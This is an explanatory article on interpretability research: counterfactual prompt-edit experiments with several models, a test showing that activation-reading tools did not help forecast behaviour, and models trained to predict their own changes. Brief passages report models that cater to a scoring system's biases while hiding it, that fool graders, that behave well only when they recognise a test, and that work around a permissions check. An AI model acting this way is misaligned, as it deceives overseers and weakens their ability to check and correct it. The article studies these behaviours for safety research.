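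4. A language model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One investigation concerned a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min.

The first part of randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma worked through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. CHIVE tried various edits, with these approximate results.

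| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "max" and "min" become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| The function appears without the rest of the program | 93% |
| A comment explains what "max" and "min" do | 73% |
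| The user asks the model to find bugs | 43% |

The names cause the mistake, but either one alone seldom produces it, and the surrounding program hardly matters. Edits like these separate factors that came together in the original prompt. The edits don't show how the names mislead the model. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the computation inside.

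Another investigation closely resembles the stocking experiment. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and the reasoning it wrote before answering cited the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list. When CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times in 30. A commenter on the forum version of the study suggested that lists of shows in the training text may usually start with the best one, which would explain how the model learned to favor the first show.

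### Three tools that read internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a forecasting test. From each investigation they took up to two true and up to two false claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE had measured a change of at least 50 points for the true claims and at most 15 for the false ones. The false claims were hard to dismiss because they involved edits the investigating model had chosen to test.

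Another language model, the predictor, then saw the original conversation, the behaviour and how often it occurred, and the proposed edit. It had to give the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the activity inside the model under study:

- An activation oracle answers questions in plain language about the activity during a chosen part of the conversation.
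- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at chosen words.
- A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona", lists the most active features at chosen words, with a label for each.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

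| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The researchers varied how many requests Opus could make and how many words it could examine, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but none of these changes helped. The tools also gave no advantage when Qwen3-8B was the model under study, whether or not it reasoned in writing first.

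### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors did use the tools' output. For example, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The tool's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

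In other cases the tool misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for their channels, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting for an unrelated function. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the tool described activity about famous streamers at that point. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it stopped the behaviour.

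Karvonen and colleagues' main explanation is that the tools usually show the part of the prompt that matters and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. When they checked 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the link for only three. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already tell from the conversation.

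The difference between observing a factor and setting it also applies inside a network. A concept that is active at the word where a mistake occurs may be causing the mistake, or it may be active only because the word is in the text. The Anthropic researchers learned more by suppressing features, because that showed which ones the answer depended on.

Tools like these had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had usually trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The word was easy to spot because it showed up in the model's activity even though it appeared nowhere in the prompt.

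The tracing study included a case like this, in which the model had learned to cater to the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, and not to disclose this. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 short prompts when the researchers formatted them as a chat, but in only one without that format. When they suppressed that feature and related ones, the chance of an unrequested extra rhyme after a poem fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The feature's activity had suggested a possible cause, and the intervention confirmed it. In a typical CHIVE case, the cause is already visible in the prompt, along with several details that don't affect the answer.

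Some researchers value interpretability tools more for suggesting causes than for confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave two earlier Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. In one of the cases, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

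### How far the result reaches

Most of the behaviours that CHIVE found were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues note that a more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model that tools could detect. They add that failing on simple behaviours is still not encouraging.

Their test also required causes that anyone could check by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, but people most want these tools for cases where that is impossible. In a comment included with the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author gives the example of a model that refrains from harming someone only because it has recognised that it is in a test. Checking this would involve varying how realistic the test looks, but it is very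 hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person. The co-author thought the CHIVE test was fair and became less confident in the tools because of it, but he had most expected them to help in other cases.

The predictors could read activity but not change it, since changing it would have come close to running the experiment they had to forecast. So the result is not evidence against interventions inside a network. The study also did not test methods that follow the connections between features, as the tracing of addition did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activity alone may not contain the causal link, in which case a tool would need access to those connections.

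The result matters because Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. One report says that a model considered its workaround for a permissions check legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the workaround illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. That seems right, though if anything their results would justify a little more doubt.

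### Training a model to predict its own changes

The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model was shown one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. On new investigations, both models predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations.

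They also improved on a kind of question they had not been trained on. A user describes a dispute and says who they think was in the wrong, the model gives its verdict, and the researchers ask whether the verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model still said yes far too rarely, in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

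Like someone who expects ibuprofen to relieve pain, these models have learned something about causes. But a model could draw its answers from its own workings, or it could learn from the training examples how it tends to behave, as an outsider would. In the second case, training has produced a better description of the model's behavior, one that covers edited prompts as well as ordinary ones.

To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen on the same data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as that other model predicted itself. This favours the second possibility, and Nisbett and Wilson would have expected much the same of people. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident,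 specific and often wrong.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found contrary evidence. It trained Qwen3.6-27B, in a separate role called the observer, to answer questions about its own behaviour. Some of the training data came from experiments generated with CHIVE's method. Test questions included whether the model had lied under pressure or changed an ethical judgement to please the user. The observer averaged 0.907 on the same scale as before, while two larger models from other companies scored 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data.

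That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of being the same model. The two trained outside models are a weak comparison, because a different outside model scored 0.828 by reading the conversations, with no such training. The two studies may disagree partly because these tests were about what the model had already done, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked about edits that nobody had yet made. The paper does not establish whether the observer is introspecting or has learned to model the assistant.

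A more telling experiment would change the model after the training and see whether its forecasts change too. Suppose further training stopped "max" and "min" from misleading Gemma. A forecaster that had only learned a description of the old Gemma would keep predicting the mistake, while one that drew on Gemma's present workings should stop. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites Guo and colleagues (2026), who found that trained self-explanations follow a model's current behaviour even though the training examples stayed the same. The paper's own observer did almost as well, scoring 0.899, after the assistant's behaviour had shifted during training, but the researchers had deliberately kept that shift small.
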